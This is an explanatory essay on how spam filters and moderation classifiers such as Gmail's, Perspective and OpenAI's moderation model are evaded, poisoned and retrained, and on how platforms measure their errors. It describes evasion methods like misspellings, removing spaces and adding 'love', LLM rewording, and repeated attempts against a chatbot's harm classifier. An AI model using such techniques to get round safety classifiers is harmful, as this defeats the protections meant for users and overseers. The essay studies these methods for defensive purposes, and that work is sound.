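Nelson and colleagues tried two defences. The first trained a small filter with and without each new email and rejected any email that made the filter's performance much worse. It identified every dictionary-style attack email without rejecting any of 120 ordinary spam messages, but it couldn't detect the selective attack, which does damage only when the target email arrives. The second defence reset the thresholds after each retraining. Legitimate mail no longer ended up in the spam category, but almost all the spam moved to "unsure", so users would have had to sort it themselves.

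Every label in these experiments was correct. The attack works because the filter learns from everything in a harmful message, including the harmless parts. The extra false positives that Dinan and colleagues found after retraining may have had a similar, though unintended, cause.

### RETVec and misspelled words

Spammers still disguise words. Google's (2023) description of its defences lists lookalike letters from other alphabets, invisible characters and large numbers of inserted keywords. Many neural filters process text as a sequence of familiar word fragments, and a single odd character can split a word into fragments that the filter cannot interpret.

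*RETVec* (Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) replaced this step for Gmail. It converts the characters of each word into binary numbers, which a small neural network turns into a list of 256 numbers representing the word. The researchers trained the network on words from 157 languages, with up to a quarter of the characters in each word deleted, inserted, replaced or swapped. The network learned to give a misspelled word nearly the same list as the correct one. A program generated all the misspellings, so the developers didn't have to wait for spammers to invent them.

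Google says that the change improved Gmail's spam detection rate by 38% and reduced false positives by 19.4%. According to the paper, the new version caught 38% of the spam that the old one would have missed. This raised the share of spam caught by only about half a percentage point, with the filter set to block 0.80% of legitimate mail. Together, the 38% and the half-point increase imply that misses fell from about 13 per 1,000 spam messages to about 8. That is a useful improvement for a service of Gmail's size, but much smaller than a 38% rise in caught spam.

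The researchers also attacked small news classifiers with programs that alter individual characters. The attacks succeeded 71.3% of the time against a classifier that used a standard method of splitting words and 44.8% against one that used RETVec. When RETVec ran without its network trained on misspellings, the success rate was 45.6%, so nearly all of the protection in this test came from its new way of encoding characters. The trained network helped more with random typing errors.

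### Machine-written spam

Language models let spammers reword messages without odd spellings or lists of unrelated words. Researchers from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda Networks examined hundreds of thousands of malicious emails and estimated that, by April 2025, language models had written at least 51% of the spam. The estimate for emails that impersonate a colleague or business partner was 14%. The lead author, quoted by Columbia Engineering, said that attackers mainly use AI to remove errors, not to change their strategy. The study included only emails that Barracuda had detected, so it can't show how often machine-written spam gets through.

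Laboratory tests suggest that reworded spam could be a serious problem for older filters. In one set of tests, SpamAssassin, a long-established free filter, let through up to 73.7% of spam reworded by a language model, compared with at most 0.4% when a program swapped words using a dictionary. Rewording with the language model cost 0.17 cents per email. A filter retrained on such messages might do much better, and in practice it would also have some information about the sender.

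Defenders can use language models too. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by now an old model, detected 97.25% of phishing in a test of 381 emails, with no false positives. The test was too small to show that the false positive rate is low enough for a large email provider. Even if all 381 emails had been legitimate, the rule of three would only rule out rates above about 0.8%, and a large provider needs a far lower rate.

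### The cost of reaching a customer

Spammers can afford to have most of their messages blocked only if sending is nearly free. In 2002, Graham put the lowest price of sending spam at about $200 per million messages and the best response rate at 15 replies per million. Suppose each reply earns the spammer $30. Without a filter, a million messages bring in $450, for a profit of $250. If a filter blocks 95% of them, they bring in $22.50, for a loss of $177.50. The spammer would have to send 20 million messages, at a cost of $4,000, to reach as many people as before.

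In this example, a filter has to block only 56% of the messages to eliminate the profit. Every disguise also weakens the sales pitch, so a message that gets through may attract fewer replies.

Spammers did not give up, although Graham thought good filters would eventually make them. Presumably they continued because sending became cheaper and some frauds earn far more than $30 per victim. But spammers need to send in bulk, which gives providers ways to stop spam without judging the text. Providers can limit how many messages a new account sends and track each sender's reputation, based partly on how often recipients complain.

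Reputation works only if senders can't send mail under somebody else's name. Three standards address this. SPF lets the owner of a domain list the servers allowed to send its mail, DKIM adds a digital signature, and DMARC lets the owner specify what receiving servers should do with mail that fails these checks. A spammer can pass all three with a newly bought domain, but complaints then count against that domain and the spammer has to buy another.

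Since February 2024, anyone who sends at least 5,000 emails a day to Gmail accounts has had to authenticate them, according to Expanded Ramblings' *Gmail Statistics (2026)*. Leave Me Alone, a company that sells inbox-cleaning software, says Google also expects bulk senders to keep complaints below 0.1% of delivered messages and never let them reach 0.3%. Google has enforced its rules more strictly since late 2025, and TechRepublic's *Gmail Spam Filter Breakdown Affects 1.8B Users* reports that Google now permanently rejects some mail before it can reach a spam folder.

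These defences would be less effective against attackers who could make money from a few messages. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* describes an experiment with 7,700 participants in which a program searched the web for information about each person and wrote a tailored email. Almost three times as many people clicked on the tailored emails as on generic phishing emails, and the personal details added very little to the cost. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* estimates that automation can make large phishing campaigns up to 50 times as profitable. An attacker with such high returns could send fewer messages from each account and attract fewer complaints.

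### What Gmail's figures measure

Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe* claims that Gmail blocks nearly 10 million spam emails a minute and more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. At that volume, a miss rate of 0.1% would let through about 14 million messages a day. Spread evenly over 1.8 billion users, that is roughly one message per user every four months.

The 99.9% figure has had more than one meaning. Van Allen (2015) based the headline *Gmail Spam Filter Getting Smarter, Now Blocks 99.9% of Spam* on a statement from Google that less than 0.1% of the mail in an average inbox was spam. This residual failure rate depends on how much spam people are sent. A filter can miss nearly 1% of spam and stay within the 0.1% limit if a tenth of incoming mail is spam, but only about 0.01% if nine-tenths is.

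Google also said in 2015 that less than 0.05% of wanted mail went to the spam folder. Google's RETVec experiment used a false positive rate sixteen times as high, and even the improved model missed about 0.8% of spam. These numbers needn't contradict each other, because the model was only one part of Gmail's filtering system and the test messages may have been unusually difficult. But outsiders can't tell how much of the 99.9% comes from a classifier that retrains on missed spam and how much from sender checks, reputation and blocked servers.

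Later announcements have the same problem. Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday* says that a new language model blocks 20% more spam than before and reviews 1,000 times as many user reports each day. A filter that already stopped 99.9% of spam couldn't stop 20% more of the same messages, so the two percentages must refer to different things. Google also says users reported 35% fewer scams in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier, but several of its defences had changed that year, and victims who were completely fooled might never have reported the scam.

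Companies have little reason to publish figures for years in which their filters got worse. Google's figures are good evidence that Gmail users see little spam, but weak evidence of how much retraining contributed.

### Why spam can get through without doing much harm

Most missed spam does a little harm to each recipient, and the harm adds up. Graham estimated that a million recipients who each spend a second deleting a message lose about five working weeks in total. If a filter misses only one message in 1,000, they lose about 17 minutes in total. Halving the misses would save another eight minutes, and hardly anyone would accept more lost mail in return. Phishing is more serious because one message can empty a bank account, but the damage is usually limited to one person or company, and a bank may be able to reverse it.

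A filter that misses one message in 1,000 can ruin a spammer who needs thousands of readers, but the same miss rate would only delay someone who needed a single answer from a chatbot about how to make a weapon. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of getting past the classifier, someone who made 1,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Harm classifiers would also lack the user reports that keep spam filters up to date. People who receive spam are its targets and have good reason to report it, but a person who receives instructions for making a weapon from a chatbot is the attacker, and won't report that the classifier missed them.

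## The record of content moderation on online platforms

User reports help social networks, forums and comment sections, though less than they help spam filters. The target of a threat can report it, but nobody reports hateful jokes posted in a group whose members all enjoy them.

### How a missed post comes to light

On a typical large platform, a classifier scores every new post, removes those that score highest and sends doubtful ones to human reviewers. Users can report posts that the classifier passed, and reviewers decide on those too. Users can appeal the removal of their posts and, on some platforms, the reviewers' rejection of their reports.

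Platforms learn about missed cases from user reports, since appeals mostly concern false positives. Human reviewers of doubtful posts also find misses, but only those that scored near the threshold. To look for misses with lower scores, a platform can have people read a random sample of the posts it left up, though very few of them will be misses.

Platforms never find out about some of the harmful posts their classifiers miss. Nobody reports a post that only sympathetic people read, or one that outsiders don't understand. The targets of abuse may not report it because they are afraid or because their earlier reports achieved nothing. A reviewer may reject a report by mistake, and if the platform trains on that decision, the classifier learns to treat the post as harmless. Retraining on reported posts therefore helps mainly against abuse that people notice and object to.

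### Typos, missing spaces and "love"

The best-known moderation classifier is Perspective, a free service that scores comments for "toxicity", roughly the chance that a rude comment will drive people out of a discussion. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched it in February 2017. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day.

Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues tested Perspective in the month of its launch. In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (2017), they took nine rude sentences from Perspective's website and misspelled the rude words or split them with dots and spaces. The toxicity scores fell from between 79% and 91% to between 2% and 20%. A misspelling that worked in one sentence usually worked in others, so an attacker could build a dictionary of them. Perspective also gave the negated sentence "It's not stupid and wrong" a score of 83%. They considered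 adversarial training as a defence but doubted that anyone could train a classifier on every variant of every word.

In *All You Need is "Love"* (2018), Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues attacked seven hate speech models with six simple programs, then retrained each model with an altered copy of every training text, both harmful and harmless. The table gives F1 scores on hate speech, which range from 0 to 1, for two of the models. One takes short runs of characters as input and the other takes whole words. The two were trained on different datasets, so scores are best compared within each model.

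| Attack | Character model | After retraining | Word model | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | – | 0.70 | – |
| Two letters swapped in a word | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| Numbers in place of letters | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| Spaces added inside words | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| All spaces removed | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| 10 to 50 common words added | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

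Retraining restored most of the lost performance, but it failed completely for the word model when an attacker removed all the spaces. The word model receives such a comment as a single unknown word, so training on comments without spaces teaches it to recognise only those exact comments. The character model still receives the individual letters, and developers can make spacing irrelevant by deleting the spaces from every text it processes. This lowered F1 by at most 0.03.

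Retraining lowered the F1 score of another of the seven models from 0.45 to 0.30 under an attack that added words from harmless tweets. Only 5% of that model's training texts were hate speech, so it probably learned to associate the added words with harmless text more strongly.

All of these tests used the same attack programs as the retraining. Perspective itself provides a small example of what can happen when the attacker changes method. Gröndahl and colleagues repeated the 2017 edits on a newer version and then tried a combination of their own, removing the spaces and adding the word "love". These are the scores for "Anyone who voted for Trump is a moron":

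| Version of the sentence | Score in 2017 | Score in the 2018 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 96% |
| With "mo.ron" | 13% | 64% |
| Without spaces, plus "love" | – | 35% |

The old edits now worked much less well, so Jigsaw had evidently changed something. The new attack still brought all nine sentences below 40%, the range Perspective labelled as unlikely to be toxic. Nine sentences are too few to estimate a success rate, and the researchers don't know whether retraining or some other change was responsible for weakening the old edits.

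### What later versions of Perspective could read

*A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that reads the raw bytes of a text and has no fixed vocabulary, so an odd spelling doesn't become an unknown word. Jigsaw launched the model in December 2021 for ten additional languages, but left the models for English and the other existing languages unchanged at that point. Gmail's RETVec later took a similar approach to spam.

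The researchers tested the new model on English comments in which a program had replaced letters with lookalikes, such as "@" for "a". Every model they tried got worse as more letters were replaced, but the new one did best at every level. They then trained it on comments with 30% of the letters disguised. After that, it performed as well as it had on clean text, where it scored a toxic comment higher than a harmless one about 86% of the time.

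Retraining helped much less with insults in ordinary words. On a collection of veiled insults and slights, even after training on similar examples, the best version scored harmful text above harmless text only 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A program can't generate large numbers of reliably labeled insinuations as it can with misspellings.

Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, still found "troubling shortcomings" when they tested Perspective on texts chosen to expose its weaknesses. One weakness was unrelated to training. According to Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, the service scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its documentation didn't mention. Users could therefore get abuse past the service by putting it after a long polite introduction.

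Jigsaw is closing Perspective. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service and cites falling demand for a standalone tool.

### Facebook's race against the clock

Perspective's users mostly sent it one comment at a time, without information about the author. Facebook could also see who was posting, from where and to whom. *Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011) describes how Facebook used this information against phishing, spam and fake accounts. In March 2011 the system checked 25 billion actions a day. The paper doesn't cover hate speech, but it explains unusually clearly how a platform approaches retraining.

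It divides the contest into four phases:

1. **Attack.** The attacker operates freely because nobody has noticed.
2. **Detect.** Facebook has noticed and is preparing a response.
3. **Defense.** The response works, and the attacker hasn't yet realised.
4. **Mutate.** The attacker is looking for a way round it.

Facebook tries to shorten the first two phases and lengthen the others. Stein and colleagues therefore say a fast response can matter more than an accurate classifier. They would prefer a filter with a 2% false positive rate today, when an attack has reached 1,000 users, to one with a 1% rate tomorrow, when it has reached 100,000. In one phishing attack they chart, the attacker used each stolen account to steal more, and message volume grew for about eight hours before the system detected the attack.

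The length of the last phase depends on what the classifier learns from. Phishers once sent messages with predictable subject lines. When Facebook filtered those, they added punctuation, formatting code and pictures. Facebook then used the network addresses the messages came from, along with users' spam reports. An attacker can easily reword a message but needs a network of hijacked computers to keep changing addresses. Stein and colleagues therefore choose features partly by how hard they are for an attacker to change, whereas most machine learning considers only how much they improve accuracy. The model by Dalvi and colleagues follows the same reasoning, assigning the attacker a penalty for every change to a message.

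Facebook also hid its responses. A suspected phisher could still see his own messages, but his targets couldn't, so he might keep sending them for some time before looking for a new method.

These tactics work best against attackers who need to send many messages. Someone who wants to threaten a former partner needs only one account and one message, and has no network of computers to lose. The platform has to rely much more on understanding the text to catch him.

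The system could also measure its own mistakes. For a small "holdout" group of users, it let through actions that it would otherwise have blocked and tracked the results. If recipients accepted friend requests that the classifier had labeled unwanted, the classifier was wrong. This method avoids the bias of waiting for appeals, but a platform could hardly use it to test a threat classifier, because that would require delivering threats to people.

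### Choosing which texts to label at OpenAI

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) explains how OpenAI built the classifier behind its moderation service, which developers can use to screen text. Harmful texts were rare in OpenAI's traffic. Of the user prompts sampled, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% contained hateful threats. Someone reading prompts at random would need to read about 590,000 to find 100 hateful threats.

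The team instead used the current classifier to help choose which texts people would label, a method called active learning. They drew a large random batch of traffic, scored it with the classifier, and selected some texts at random, some with high scores, and some with scores closest to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain.

One experiment started with 6,000 labelled public texts and added about 2,000 texts from traffic in each of three rounds. About 40% of the texts selected by active learning were undesirable in some way, compared with 3.4% of texts chosen at random. Active learning found roughly 40 hateful threats over the three rounds (0.67% of the texts it selected), compared with about 2 (0.03%) for random selection. The classifier also improved more in every category with active learning than with random selection.

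Active learning is good at finding rare harmful texts that the classifier already partly detects, but unlike adversarial training, it rarely finds those the classifier confidently passes. For example, the invented messaging service's classifier gave the veiled threat "Nice porch light" a score of 0.04. Because that score is neither high nor uncertain, only the random part of the selection could pick up the message. Otherwise, finding it would take an attacker or a user report.

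The team also generated artificial examples with a language model and hand-written templates. The next table shows how AUPRC, a summary of performance across all thresholds, changed on real traffic as the training data grew.

| Category | 90,000 public texts | Plus 69,000 artificial texts | Plus 60,000 labelled texts from traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.698 | 0.726 | 0.943 |
| Hateful content | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
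| Harassment | 0.258 | 0.326 | 0.453 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |

Real traffic helped far more than artificial text, as one would partly expect when the test also uses real traffic. The artificial texts clearly improved the classifier on hateful content but made it worse on graphic violence. In a separate trial, the team added far more machine-written texts and labeled each one according to the instructions given to the generator. Performance fell, probably because many labels were wrong, as in the experiment by Ilin and colleagues.

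Before each release, staff red-teamed the new model by hand. Markov and colleagues describe two problems they found this way, both false positives. The classifier gave high hate scores to texts containing "#", apparently because many hateful training examples were tweets, and it couldn't reliably distinguish hatred of black people from "I hate black cats!" The team wrote artificial examples to correct both problems. The paper's main results don't separate the effect of these examples from that of the other training data, so we can't judge from the paper how much the red-teaming helped.

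OpenAI has since replaced this classifier with omni-moderation, which also handles images. *OpenAI Moderation*, a page of Mozilla.ai's documentation, describes the new classifier as derived from GPT-4o. Only about 5% of the old classifier's training texts were in languages other than English. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* reports that the new classifier does better in Spanish, German, Chinese and several other languages than the old one did in English. These results come from OpenAI's own test set, so they don't show how much longer an attacker would need to evade it. OpenAI now lets developers get moderation scores for a prompt and its answer in the same request that generates the answer.

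### Labels that go out of date

Whether a classifier has missed a case depends on the rule and on how the text is interpreted, and both can change. Suppose developers correctly label "More parcels arriving next week" as harmless in January. Some members of a forum then start calling immigrants "parcels", and by June half of the people who post that sentence mean it as abuse. Keeping the January examples teaches the classifier to allow the abuse, but relabelling them all as harmful would teach it to block posts from people waiting for a delivery.

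People use coded language to evade political censorship as well as to abuse others. *Identifying Different Layers of Online Misogyny* (2022) describes how political activists in China replaced censored words with others that sound the same to get past keyword filters on the social network Weibo. The evasion works the same way whatever the filter is for, and a platform that retrains on evasions will get better at enforcing whatever rules it has.

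Those rules also change, and Hartmann and colleagues note that platforms have loosened them since 2024. If a platform has collected 10,000 missed insults and then decides to permit a third of them, about 3,300 of its training examples now carry the wrong label. Unless somebody relabels them, the classifier will keep blocking posts that the platform allows.

Differences in how datasets define harm can affect a classifier's score more than differences between models. One of the models that Gröndahl and colleagues tested had an F1 score of 0.86 on texts from its own dataset and between 0.24 and 0.50 on three others, whose creators defined harm differently. When the researchers retrained the models on each dataset in turn, all the models did about equally well. A classifier's low score on another dataset may therefore result as much from a different definition of harm as from an inability to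 recognise it.

An outsider may not know that a classifier has changed. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) took about 99,000 text fragments that Perspective had scored before September 2020 and scored them again in February 2023. The number scoring above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676. The texts were identical, so the drop came from a change in Perspective, but anyone comparing old results with new ones could have mistaken it for a real fall in toxicity. The new scores may have been more accurate, or they may just have been lower for toxic and harmless text alike. If they were just lower, an operator who kept the old threshold would have missed more abuse.

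Researchers also used Perspective to label training texts and to grade the resulting models. Hartmann and colleagues point out that this hides Perspective's errors. If a new classifier has learned to miss the same insults as Perspective, a test that uses Perspective's labels will count those misses as correct.

OpenAI says that omni-moderation's scores should stay more consistent between versions. Hartmann and colleagues object that developers access it through the name "omni-moderation-latest", and the model behind that name can change. However, OpenAI's *Omni moderation information for developers* also names a dated version, omni-moderation-2024-09-26.

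Some newer classifiers, including Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard (2025), read the rules along with the text. An operator can change a rule by editing the instructions, without relabelling thousands of examples. This helps more with policy changes than with evasion, because a written rule against insulting immigrants helps only if the model knows that "parcels" means immigrants. Hartmann and colleagues add that operators tend to keep no better records of their instructions than of their models, so old results may be just as hard to reproduce.

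### Who gets blocked by mistake

In Jigsaw's early tests, its Perspective classifier scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) gives the usual explanation. Most of the training comments that mentioned a race, religion or gender were toxic, so the classifier learned to treat the mention itself as a sign of toxicity. OpenAI's classifier made the same kind of error with the phrase "all immigrants." Of the 21 training examples containing it, 17 were hateful.

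Adversarial training can easily make this bias worse. Attackers trying to write hate speech will mention the groups it targets, so each missed case they find adds another hateful example that names the group. The name becomes a stronger signal of hate after every round unless somebody also adds harmless sentences about the same groups, as Vidgen and colleagues did with their edited pairs. OpenAI used a similar remedy, with artificial texts that put groups of people and ordinary objects into the same negative sentences, so that neither the group nor the insult was enough by itself to mark a text as hateful. This accompanied the rise in AUPRC on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551, but Markov and colleagues say some of the bias remained.

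Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective. They report that it wrongly flags African-American English unusually often, along with posts by and about LGBTQ people and slurs that members of a group use among themselves. It also flags people who quote or answer hate speech to oppose it. Perspective misses much of the hate aimed at the same groups, which leaves them less protected. Its errors also vary by language. One study found that an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

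Outsiders can measure these differences, but Jigsaw hasn't published enough about its labelling for them to identify the cause. The labellers may have misread the dialect, their instructions may have been poor, or the training texts may have been unrepresentative. Lees and colleagues found that the newer model did well for most of the groups and languages they tested. In Korean and Japanese, however, harmless sentences containing the word for "homosexual" scored at least as high as toxic sentences without it about half the time or more.

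An overall false positive rate can hide errors concentrated in one group of posts. Suppose that 2% of a platform's harmless posts mention being gay, and that the classifier wrongly blocks 20% of those but only 0.5% of the others. Its overall false positive rate is only 0.89%. A retrained classifier could miss fewer harmful posts and keep almost the same overall rate while wrongly blocking 30% of the first group and 0.3% of the second. Holding the false positive rate constant is a fair way to compare two classifiers only if the developers also check which kinds of posts are wrongly blocked.

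### What platforms' own statistics measure

Platforms often publish the share of removed posts that they found before any user reported them. This share is usually high, but it excludes harmful posts that nobody found, so readers may wrongly conclude that the classifier catches nearly everything. The table gives invented figures for three months on a forum that receives 1,000 hateful posts a month.

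| | Removed by the classifier | Removed after a report | Never found | Share of removals found first by the platform | Share of hateful posts caught by the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 475 | 25 | 500 | 95% | 47.5% |
| Month 2 | 475 | 5 | 520 | 99% | 47.5% |
| Month 3 | 800 | 100 | 100 | 89% | 80% |

In the second month the classifier is no better, but users have given up reporting, so the published share of removals that the platform found first rises. In the third month the share falls, even though the classifier is much better, because users report more. The share also rises when the classifier removes harmless posts. If it had also deleted 500 of them in the first month, the share would have been 97.5%.

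Prevalence is more informative. To estimate it, a platform has people label a random sample of posts, or of views of posts, and calculates the share that breaks the rules. Among posts left up, this is the residual failure rate, and it includes misses that nobody reported. OpenAI's figures of 0.04% and 0.017% instead describe what users sent, not what a filter let through. Prevalence can still fall for reasons unrelated to the classifier, such as people writing fewer hateful posts or the platform narrowing its definition of hate. And if the labellers don't know what "parcels" means, they will miss the same posts as the classifier.

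Appeals give an equally incomplete view of false positives. Suppose a platform's classifier removes 100,000 posts, 10,000 of them wrongly. Users appeal only 5,000 of the removals, 2,000 of them with good reason, and reviewers restore 1,800 posts. Although 10% of the removals were wrong, the platform could truthfully report that 36% of appeals succeed, or that it reversed only 1.8% of its removals.

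The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish error rates for their automated moderation and to count the decisions they reverse after complaints. In this example, a platform that counted every removal as correct unless it was reversed on appeal would report 98.2% accuracy. To estimate the true figure of 90%, it would have to recheck a random sample of all removals, including those that nobody appealed.
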